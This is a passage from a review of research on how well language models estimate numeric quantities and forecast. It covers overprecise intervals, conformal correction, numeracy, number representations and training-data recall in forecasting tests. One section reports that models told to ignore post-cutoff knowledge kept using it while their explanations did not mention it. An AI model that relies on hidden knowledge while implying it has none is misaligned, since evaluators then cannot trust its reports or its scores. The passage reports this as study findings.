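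Renda and colleagues also compared models' estimates with estimates from small samples of real data. An analyst who wants the average weight of a subgroup, for example, could weigh five of its members instead of asking a model. The table shows how often estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the truth than estimates from five or thirty real records. The last column shows how often combining the model's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the five records alone.

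| Subject | Model beats 5 records | Model beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% |
| Start-up finance | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Labour market | 37% | 9% | 71% |

In finance, the model did as well against thirty records as against five, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even thirty companies give an unreliable average. The last column suggests that a model's distribution can be useful even when its calibration is poor. But the number of wins doesn't show how large the losses were. On the health statistics, o4-mini beat the five records three times out of four, yet its average CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, was 17% worse.

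### Newer models with data to analyse

All of these tests used models released before the latest generation. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a different kind of task. When a task asked for a range, the model received a short story and a table of artificial data, and had to estimate, with a 95% interval, how much one thing in the story affected another. A computer program generated the data, so the researchers knew the true effect and no model could have memorised it.

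Across all twelve models, the intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time. GPT-6 Astra reached 46%. Coverage was 79% when the models had clean data, but only 29% when their only measurements of important variables were very noisy.

The newest models can therefore still be badly overprecise, but calculating an interval from a table of data is a somewhat different skill from judging next year's population of Montréal. The eight leading models nearly always calculated their intervals with standard statistical methods, and used much the same methods whether the interval succeeded or failed. A human analyst who ran the same script would get the same interval. Standard methods allow for the limited number of rows in the table, but can easily leave out the error from reconstructing a variable from noisy measurements.

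### How much wider the ranges would have to be

Coverage figures are easier to compare after converting each shortfall into a width. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations and 79.1% lie within 1.256. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would then need to be 1.645/1.256, or about 1.3, times as wide. The same calculation gives these results for the other tests:

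| Test and model | Stated chance | Coverage | Implied widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
| Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 times |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, best | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
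| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, worst | 95% | 9% | 17 times |

These are rough figures. The assumption fails if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, if the estimates are systematically too high or too low, or if some intervals are about right and others are far too narrow.

The calculation fails badly on the data from Leban and colleagues. Coverage was 39%, and the calculation predicts that making every interval 3.6 times as wide would raise it to 93%. Coverage would have risen only to about 70%, because half of the intervals that missed needed more widening than that. In 72% of the misses, the model's estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow, typically needing to be 2.7 times as wide. In another 27%, the estimate was well off, and the interval typically needed to be 7.1 times as wide.

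The bell curve probably doesn't fit the errors on QuantSightBench either. GPT-5.4's intervals contained 75.3% of true values, and its average log interval score was 7.32. Bell-curve errors on the log scale could produce both figures only if the top of its typical interval were about 35 times the bottom. More likely, a minority of questions had enormous misses or extremely wide intervals. Widening every range by a third would barely help a forecast that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

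### Correcting ranges with past errors

Conformal adjustment avoids the bell curve by using a model's actual record. Suppose a city has a model's 90% ranges for the cost of 19 finished projects, and wants a better range for a new one. The version that Epstein and colleagues used works like this:

1. For each finished project, measure how far the true cost fell outside the range. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
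2. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the stated chance by the number of projects plus one, and round up. Here 0.90 × 20 is 18, so take the 18th result.
4. Extend both ends of the new range by that amount. If the 18th result is $2 million, a range of $10–14 million becomes $8–16 million.

This works because, if the new project is like the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 18, however badly calibrated the model was. But the method needs at least 99 past cases to produce a 99% range.

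Epstein and colleagues calculated the correction from 500 questions and applied it to another 500. Coverage came close to the stated level for all three commercial models. The average interval score improved by 25% for the 90% intervals and 59% for the 99% intervals.

Adding the same amount to every range makes little sense when the questions have different units. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* therefore measured each error as a multiple of the width of the model's interval and used those multiples to widen the intervals. Coverage then approached 95% in most cases. The intervals typically had to become four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as the paper says, because its formula extends the new interval by two to five times the old width on each side of the estimate.

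The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new question could just as well have been one of the old ones. If the old questions were about road repairs, for example, the guarantee doesn't apply to questions about a new kind of bridge. Changing the model can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines this with multiple-choice questions, where the method produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. In one test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was almost exactly at the 70% target when the correction came from the same version of the model. With the worst mismatch between versions, coverage was about 8 points below the target.

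Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across questions. The adjusted ranges could be too wide for easy projects and too narrow for hard ones, and the city would not know whether a given project was easy or hard.

### Confidence in yes-or-no answers

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to participants in an online study. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people but much more overconfident. Among the five models, average confidence exceeded accuracy by anywhere from 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5).

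The difference was greatest when the models were less than certain. People who were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, so they were about as overconfident as the better models. Their accuracy fell by about 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, so they became less overconfident and eventually slightly underconfident. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for the same drop in confidence. At 90% confidence, people would therefore be right about 76% of the time, and these two models about 55% to 60%.

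In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. The participants' accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by another 4, or by almost 8 if they also saw how confident the model was.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that models' confidence also responds too weakly to difficulty. Three chat models answered science questions at school, college and expert level. GPT-4o got 95% of the school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 0.03, but only 35% of the expert chemistry questions, with a calibration error of 0.49. Asking for confidence separately from the answers improved calibration on hard questions but sometimes worsened it on easy ones.

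Xu and colleagues compared their models with the people in Moore and Healy's quizzes, who adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better. Those people scored about 81 percentage points lower on the hard quizzes than on the easy ones, while their overconfidence rose by about 10 points, a slope of roughly 0.12. On LifeEval, the slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. The tasks differed, so the slopes are only loosely comparable, but the weak response to difficulty may be mainly a problem with chat models.

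This is the best evidence that people are better calibrated than models, but the people were members of the public, not specialists, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The questions also asked for confidence in an answer rather than a range. People do much worse when they have to set a range themselves, so the result may not carry over.

### Overprecise but still competitive

A model that misses the 90% target may still do better than an expert. By the bell-curve calculation, the finance executives' ranges for share returns needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to meet their target, and the IT professionals' ranges about 2.8 times as wide. The ranges from the models in QuantSightBench needed to be between 1.3 and 1.9 times as wide. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the models were better calibrated, but it does mean we can't assume that experts' ranges are any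 wider.

QuantSightBench's results are also compatible with the tournament results. The strongest models' ranges contained the true value about as often as those of the imaginary bots in the earlier petrol-price example, and the bots still outscored perfectly calibrated people.

Coverage of 9% to 44% is much harder to reconcile with competitive scores. But those figures come from single models that mostly answered obscure questions without looking anything up, while the Metaculus bot team pooled ten systems, most of which could search the news.

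## Does skill with numbers explain it?

An engineer can know a lot about bridges and still misjudge the cost of one through bad arithmetic. Suppose a bridge would cost $100 million today and costs rise by 5% a year. In ten years it would cost about $163 million, but an engineer who forgets to compound the growth would estimate $150 million. The same engineer may also be unsure what a 90th percentile is. A language model that always handles growth rates, proportions and percentiles correctly could therefore make more accurate estimates than a specialist who knows more about bridges.

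If numeracy explains the models' good results, their advantage should extend to quantities that nobody has published, because arithmetic works on any figures. Their answers should be equivalent whether a question gives costs in euros or dollars, and whichever of two options it lists first. Their quantiles should also be coherent. A forecaster whose 90th percentile for a cost is $180 million should put the chance of a higher cost at 10% and never give a 95th percentile below $180 million.

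### Testing numeracy in people

Lipkus and colleagues published one of the most widely used numeracy tests in 2001. Its 11 questions are mostly about risk, and a typical one asks which of several chances of falling ill is greatest. Many educated people get nearly all of them right. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely and colleagues published in 2012, has four harder problems. In its adaptive version, a computer picks the next problem based on earlier answers, so each person gets at most three.

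Among the Swedish adults Winman and colleagues studied, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The tests therefore measure partly different skills, and a study's result can depend on which one it uses. Winman and colleagues averaged the two scores with a third, from a questionnaire on which people rated their own ability.

People who work on a subject are not always good with its numbers. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* compared attendees of the 2016 United Nations climate conference with students. The attendees scored 48% on a numeracy test and the students 84%. The attendees also overestimated how well they had understood the graphs by 14 percentage points, compared with 4 for the students, although the two groups' average calibration error did not differ significantly. Not all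 conference attendees are specialists, so this is only modest evidence that experts lack numeracy.

### Numeracy and calibration

Winman and colleagues asked people whether 100 statements about countries, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica", were true, and how sure they were of each answer. The correlation between numeracy and overconfidence was −0.33, so numeracy accounted for about 11% of the variation in overconfidence between people. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, reasoning ability and the number of correct answers, the link was weaker but still significant, and a person one standard deviation above another in numeracy was about 2 percentage points less overconfident. In the more numerate half of the sample, average overconfidence was indistinguishable from zero.

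Winman and colleagues attribute the link to the way people read the probability scale, which they describe with a formula that one can write in terms of odds:

perceived odds = (stated odds)^k

When k is 1, a person reads the scale correctly. When k is 0.5, a stated chance of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) feels like 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Someone who is 75% sure will therefore say "90%" and be right 75% of the time. This person judges their uncertainty well but chooses the wrong number to express it. The calibration curves of the less numerate people bent as the formula predicts.

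Numeracy helped much less with coherence. Winman and colleagues also joined the statements in pairs, such as "France has more inhabitants than Peru and Sweden has more inhabitants than Estonia". A pair can't be more probable than either of its statements, but in 50% of cases people rated it as more probable than at least one of them. More numerate people made this mistake only slightly less often.

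These results concern confidence in true-or-false answers. For ranges, the best evidence is the COVID-19 survey by Recchia and colleagues, who gave the Berlin test to their laypeople. In April 2020, everyone estimated four figures for the end of the year, with ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. One of the figures was the number of people infected in the country where they lived, the UK, which turned out to be about 6.4 million:

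| Group | Median estimate of infections | Typical error | Coverage, infections | Average coverage, all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All laypeople | 250,000 | 26-fold | 8% | 12% |
| Most numerate quarter of laypeople | 800,000 | 8-fold | 12% | 16% |
| Specialists | 4 million | 3-fold | 40% | 44% |

The most numerate laypeople made much smaller errors than laypeople in general, but their ranges contained the true values only slightly more often. The specialists' ranges did so nearly three times as often. Recchia and colleagues did not test the specialists' numeracy, so some of that advantage may come from skill with numbers. But even the most numerate laypeople fell about 59 percentage points short of the 75% target, so most of the advantage probably came from knowing about epidemics. Recchia and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the specialists had seen early estimates of the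 fatality rate. However, all four questions concerned the same pandemic, and some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, which could make numeracy look more important than it is.

### Numeracy and forecasting skill

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* why numeracy should help with forecasting. One question in their geopolitical tournament asked whether the price of oil would exceed $115 a barrel by a certain date. A numerate forecaster would check how far the current price was from $115 and how often prices had moved that far over a similar length of time.

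Among their 743 forecasters, though, numeracy had a correlation of only −0.09 with forecasting error. (A negative figure means that people with higher scores made smaller errors.) The correlation was low partly because the numeracy test barely distinguished between the forecasters. It had three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of people got right. Its reliability was 0.11, where 1 would mean a test free of random error. The standard correction for unreliable measures divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The reliability of the forecasting scores was 0.88, so the corrected figure is −0.09/√(0.11 × 0.88), or about −0.29. A correction this large is very uncertain, but it shows that the original result isn't evidence of a weak link.

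Harder tests give similar figures. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected correlations from many studies of forecasting skill, including these:

| Measure | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Numeracy, three-question test | −0.09 |
| Numeracy, Berlin test | −0.15 to −0.28 |
| Completing a series of numbers | −0.15 to −0.34 |
| Political knowledge | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Coherence of probability judgements | −0.39 to −0.50 |
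| Skipping questions that have no correct answer | −0.46 |

Even at the highest Berlin figure, numeracy accounts for only about 8% of the differences between forecasters. Coherence was a better predictor, and so was skipping questions that nobody could answer. Skipping them depends on noticing that one doesn't know, which has little to do with arithmetic. The samples and scoring differed between studies, so small differences in the table mean little. The studies also measured forecasting error with versions of the Brier score, so numeracy could be improving either calibration or accuracy.

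### Correlation and cause

Numerate people tend to differ from others in ways that could also make them better forecasters. In the Swedish sample, numeracy correlated at 0.46 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. Winman and colleagues allowed for abstract reasoning, but they could not allow for every other difference, such as an interest in statistics or a habit of checking one's work.

The link between numeracy and calibration can also disappear when researchers account for other variables. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* tested people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Less numerate people were more overconfident, and so were people with less math anxiety. When the analysis included both, along with general anxiety and gender, only math anxiety significantly predicted overconfidence. The analysis used people's ratings of their own numeracy, which may partly reflect how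 they feel about numbers.

An experiment is better evidence of cause. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of tournaments in which some forecasters received less than an hour of training in probability judgement. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Training also reduced overconfidence, as the earlier evidence on political forecasters showed.

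However, the training taught reasoning about probability rather than arithmetic. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that people learned to compare an event with several groups of similar past events, average the available predictions and extend trends, and were warned about overconfidence. The training therefore shows that such reasoning can be taught and is useful, but not that calculating better would be enough.

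Another result in the same overview fits the numeracy explanation well. More than half of the gain from training came from reducing noise, meaning random variation in people's forecasts, although the researchers had expected training to work by correcting biases. Noise reduction also accounted for more than half of the gains from working in teams and from grouping the best forecasters together. A model that applied the same calculation to every question would avoid much of this noise, as well as some of the overprecision that comes from making some intervals too narrow and others too wide. Whether models are that consistent depends on how they process numbers.

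### How a model represents a number

A language model receives a number as tokens. Some models split 4760000 into seven single digits, while others split it into groups of up to three, such as 476, 000 and 0. No single token shows how large the number is, so the model has to work that out from the digits and their positions. Scientific notation is also difficult because the size of a number such as 5.7 × 10² depends heavily on the exponent, which comes last.

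Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether models work out the size correctly. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and compared the models' answers with what was going on inside them. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Yuchi and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and adds a constant:

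predicted log₂(number) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the number, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. If such a simple formula can recover the number's size, the hidden state must contain that information in an easily usable form.

For one model, Mistral-7B, the probe's typical error was 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The first figure makes the model look better than it is, because the probe had adapted to a narrow format. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa. Still, a 19% error on real text is small enough to distinguish thousands from millions.

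Estimating the two sizes separately was too imprecise for close comparisons. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the two estimates did no better than guessing. But a second probe, which looked for the comparison itself after the model had processed the whole question, was right between 93.5% and 98.9% of the time. The models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time:

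| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% | 96% |
| Average of seven small models | 57% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

The way models split numbers doesn't explain these differences by itself. Llama-2 and Qwen3 both split numbers into single digits, yet one scored at chance and the other scored 70%.

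The large gap between the first two columns is not a fair measure of what the models failed to express, because Yuchi and colleagues fitted the probes on 8,000 examples, while the models saw only one before answering. Llama-2 chose whichever position had held the correct answer in that example, and switched its choice when the researchers reversed the example. After training on the same 8,000 examples, the models averaged 92% in their written answers, which closes most of the gap. More examples in the prompt also helped.

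There is some evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models to improve the probe's comparison as well as the written answer, average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, and six of the seven models improved. The experiment did not change the representations directly while a model was answering, so it can't show exactly how the models use them.

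GPT-4.1, the stronger model, was right 94% of the time without writing out any reasoning, which may be the more important result for forecasting. Its errors were more common when the two numbers were close. All the models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, so the comparison is easy once a model converts 5.7 × 10² to 570. Current leading models can do this conversion. Weak number handling could still cause occasional large errors and may contribute to the lower coverage at large magnitudes, but it can't be the main reason that the best models' ranges are too narrow.

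### From the numbers in a prompt to the probability of an answer

A model can recognise which of two numbers is larger without assigning probabilities in proportion to them. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested this with short stories in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to name the colour that comes out. The chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

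The study covered 12 models and about 200,000 problems. For each problem, Lovering and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When a model puts all its probability on two options, this distance is √2 times the error in either probability. The original figures for the marble problems are therefore easy to convert into percentage points:

| Rule or model | Distance | Average error in probability |
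|---|---|---|
| Always give the larger number 70% | 0.15 | 11 points |
| Choose probabilities at random | 0.27 | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 points |
| Always give the larger number 100% | 0.47 | 33 points |
| Always give the first option 100% | 0.71 | 50 points |

GPT-4o did only slightly better than a rule that puts all the probability on the larger number. Always putting 70% on the larger number would have been far more accurate, and no model beat that rule. On longer word problems, no model beat even the first rule, although some of the GPT models' shortfall came from giving much of their probability to words other than the two valid options.

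The models' answers also depended on details that should not matter, such as the order of the colours. Lovering and colleagues tested each ordered pair of colours on 100 pairs of numbers, with the larger number first in half of them. GPT-4o-mini favoured purple every time when "purple" came before "white", but when "white" came first, it favoured the colour with the larger number in 99 of the 100 cases. Llama-3.1-8B tended to choose the second option.

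Calibration also depended on how often the numbers appear in ordinary text. Numbers ending in 5, for example, are more common than numbers ending in 7. Models not yet trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated on marble problems when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. The GPT models, which had received such training, were better calibrated when the difference was larger. A system that handled numbers only by their value would show neither effect.

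A later re-test found no clear improvement. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), from Kensho, where much of the original team worked, tested newer models on 10,000 new problems each. GPT-4o still had the best average score. GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first colour. GPT-5.2 compared the numbers correctly every time and chose the colour with the larger one, but it put nearly all its probability on that colour even when the numbers were almost equal.

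The tests measured the probability behind a model's one-word answer, so they don't show that models are unable to state a probability. Stating the chance of red would take only a simple division. OpenAI also reveals these probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when the user turns reasoning off, so the re-test didn't test how either model does when it works through a problem first. The results matter most to someone who judges a model's uncertainty from repeated answers. With the marbles, GPT-5.2 would say "red" nearly every time, and the user would wrongly conclude that red was almost certain.

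### Arithmetic does not measure ignorance

Numeracy explains some of the models' success. AI systems did best on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which call for routine work with statistics, and people lose accuracy on such work through slips and inconsistency. Numeracy may also make models better than less numerate people at turning a feeling of confidence into a percentage.

The evidence for the explanation's other predictions is weaker. Some models change their answers when the options are reordered, so they aren't stable under changes of wording. Yuchi and colleagues point out that 5 miles is more than 50 metres, but they left units out of their comparisons. A fair test of stability would need to include units.

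The quantiles are also sometimes incoherent. A 95% interval should contain the 90% interval for the same quantity, so its coverage shouldn't be lower. In the test by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 4 points lower for 95% intervals than for 90% intervals. If the questions were the same, the model's 95% interval missed an answer that its 90% interval contained on at least 4% of them. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but a numerate forecaster should follow a rule this basic.

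The clearest counterexample comes from unfamiliar quantities. The leading models nearly always used standard statistical methods on the artificial data in Leban and colleagues' test, but their intervals were still far too narrow.

Correct arithmetic isn't enough, as the bridge example shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks construction costs will rise by 4% to 6% a year. Compounded over ten years, $100 million becomes $148–179 million. If the evidence can't support a range narrower than 1% to 9% a year, the result should be $110–237 million, which is more than four times as wide. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first forecast is too narrow because the forecaster misjudged the limits of the evidence on construction costs. A model can make the same mistake even if it calculates perfectly.

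## Does recall of training data explain it?

A language model can score well on a forecasting question by recalling the answer from its training data instead of estimating it. In June 2014, when US unemployment was 6.1%, a sensible 90% range for the rate a year later might have been two percentage points wide. The rate turned out to be 5.3%. A model that has since read that figure can give a range of 5.2% to 5.4%, which is narrow, contains the true value and earns an excellent interval score. That score is no evidence of how well the model would predict next year's rate.

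Memory can help in three ways. The model may have seen the answer, or other people's forecasts of it, such as a central bank's projection. It may also know base rates, meaning how often such events happen and how much such quantities usually move. Knowing base rates is a legitimate part of expertise, as when a demographer remembers how fast cities grow. But recalling the answer invalidates a forecasting test, because the answer won't exist yet when someone relies on the model for a real forecast.

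If a model recalls people's forecasts, comparing its forecasts with theirs is invalid. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained on that page could match the crowd without any forecasting skill.

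### How precisely a model can recall economic figures

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. The dates ran from January 1990 to February 2025, past the end of the model's training data in October 2023.

| Series | Average error before the cut-off | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
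| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |

The errors rose sharply for every series after the cut-off, although the figures in the last column are rough because the later period covers only 17 months. For the unemployment rate, the average error became almost nine times as large. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 90% ranges based on the model's errors before the cut-off would contain the true rate only about 15% of the time afterwards.

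GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide to the size of its errors. For the S&P 500, the correlation between confidence and error size was −0.14 before the cut-off and −0.10 after it, where −1 would mean that higher confidence perfectly predicted smaller errors. The model still gave a figure for 292 of the 354 trading days after the cut-off.

Recall was also uneven. GPT-4o reproduced the monthly change in US payrolls exactly for the last decade before the cut-off, but its average error over the whole period was 66%. In that decade, its average error on share prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

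Accurate recall of index levels also did not guarantee accurate returns. If a model can recall the S&P 500's level at the start and end of a month to within 0.6%, those levels are enough to calculate the month's return to within about a percentage point. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the returns directly, its answers were off by an average of 3.4 points for months before its training cut-off, no better than the 3.2 points for months after it. It got the direction right far more often before the cut-off, 85% of the time compared with 42% after.

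Recall can be hard to detect from average error. When the prompt included the closing levels from the previous two days, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cut-off and 0.64% after it. An index seldom moves far in a day, so a forecaster who knows only yesterday's level can justify a narrow range. Recall was evident only in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right 81% of the time before the cut-off and 54% after it.

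### Telling a model to forget

Researchers testing models on past events often tell them to ignore anything that happened later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same as for earlier quarters. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right in 9 of the other 13.

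The lower score doesn't show that the model had forgotten anything. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's answers alone cannot establish whether it relied on recall. However the researcher words the instruction, a good answer may come from skill or recall, and a bad one from real or feigned ignorance.

The proof is convincing about single answers, but it allows no outside assumptions, and researchers can often justify some. If people find two sets of questions equally hard, and a model does far better on the set from before its cut-off, recall is the obvious explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, made this comparison with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments:

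| | Settled before all the cut-offs | Settled after all the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, people's early forecasts | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Brier score, average of the models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of their gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. On questions from after the cut-offs, the models' lead disappeared. Their average score was level with that of the early human forecasts and barely better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

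Each model's error also jumped at its own training cut-off rather than at a common date. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on later questions.

Reading a model's explanation doesn't reliably expose recall. Li, Wang and colleagues found no mention of later events in 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models that had the instruction, yet these models kept a larger advantage on old questions than the others did. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting each explanation into claims, checking the date of each, and regenerating the forecast from those that pass. This should remove the leaks that a model writes down, but it may miss knowledge that affects the forecast without appearing in the text.

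In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for recall by changing the date in the prompt. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model must forecast the rate a year ahead without using any knowledge from after May 2002. Using the 1990s as a guide, Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, predicted that the Fed would raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of its next eight meetings, to 5.0%. The Fed did exactly that. The model's reasoning is sensible, but a model that remembered the answer might have written the same thing.

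To separate the two, Eliseev and Seleznev repeat the question with the same economic figures but give the model a current date far beyond its release. A model that used only the permitted information should produce the same spread of forecasts. None of the models they tested did. A careful forecaster might trust patterns from the 1990s less after several more decades, so a different spread doesn't prove that the model recalled the data, but it is a good reason to distrust the model's record on past interest rates.

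### How answers leak into a test

A model with no memory of an event can still infer the answer from the choice of test questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and that a researcher in 2025 includes the question in a test of settled events. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had settled early like this. The remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

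A related problem is that questions written from news reports can hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One test asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of that test's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such hints.

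Search tools are probably the largest source of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for background on 393 settled Metaculus questions, using Google's date filter to exclude pages from after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

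Some of these pages were old but had newer material added to them. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. Others revealed information by what they left out, such as a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

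On 93 of the questions, an open model from OpenAI had a Brier score of 0.242 when given leak-free pages and 0.108 when given only pages that leaked major information. The difference is larger than it would be on an ordinary test, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which a page gave the answer and removed the other pages that would normally appear with it. But a much smaller difference could still reverse a comparison between models and people.

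Filtering the results again reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found that 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cut-off. If leaks are independent, a model has a 24% chance of seeing at least one in 20 results and a 75% chance in 100. Many of those facts would be irrelevant to the question. A search engine's ranking can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

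A model's official cut-off date may be wrong. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, a month after its official cut-off. When the system message gave the cut-off as November, its answer included the correct day. This could have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date instead of the official cut-off, since the weights of most models don't change after release.

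### Remedies and their limits

The cleanest way to rule out recall of the answer is to ask about events that haven't happened. Metaculus and ForecastBench do this, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates models' estimates of economic figures before their official release. Models can still copy published forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every model the market price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

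The main limit is the short period of data available after the cut-off. With seventeen months of data, the share of correct predictions has a margin of error of up to 24 percentage points, too wide to distinguish moderate skill from none. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to studies that report a long record from before the cut-off and add a few later months as a check, because the later data should be the main result if there are enough to be informative. Eliseev and Seleznev add that a model's knowledge of the world is most current just after its cut-off. A good score on the first few months may therefore overstate how well the model will do a year later, unless it can search for news.

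Unpublished data let researchers test for recall without waiting for new outcomes. *CFOs Meet LLMs* asked GPT-5.4 to predict 6,075 answers that finance executives gave about their optimism between 2002 and 2025. The individual answers are unpublished, and Duke University's agreement with OpenAI keeps them out of training. However, the survey publishes quarterly reports, so a model could recall the general mood. In one check, with a cut-off of 14 February 2020, the predictions showed no sign of the coming pandemic. This is reassuring but covers only one quarter. The study also tests predictions of executives' opinions, so it can't show how well a model forecasts the economy.

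Anonymising the data doesn't reliably hide which company it describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, dates, places and numbers from executives' opening statements on calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls from small companies. Masking worked better on single headlines. For the largest companies, the model named the right one 7.5% of the time, against 1.4% by guessing. Masking therefore works best on text that contains little information, which is also the least useful text for forecasting.

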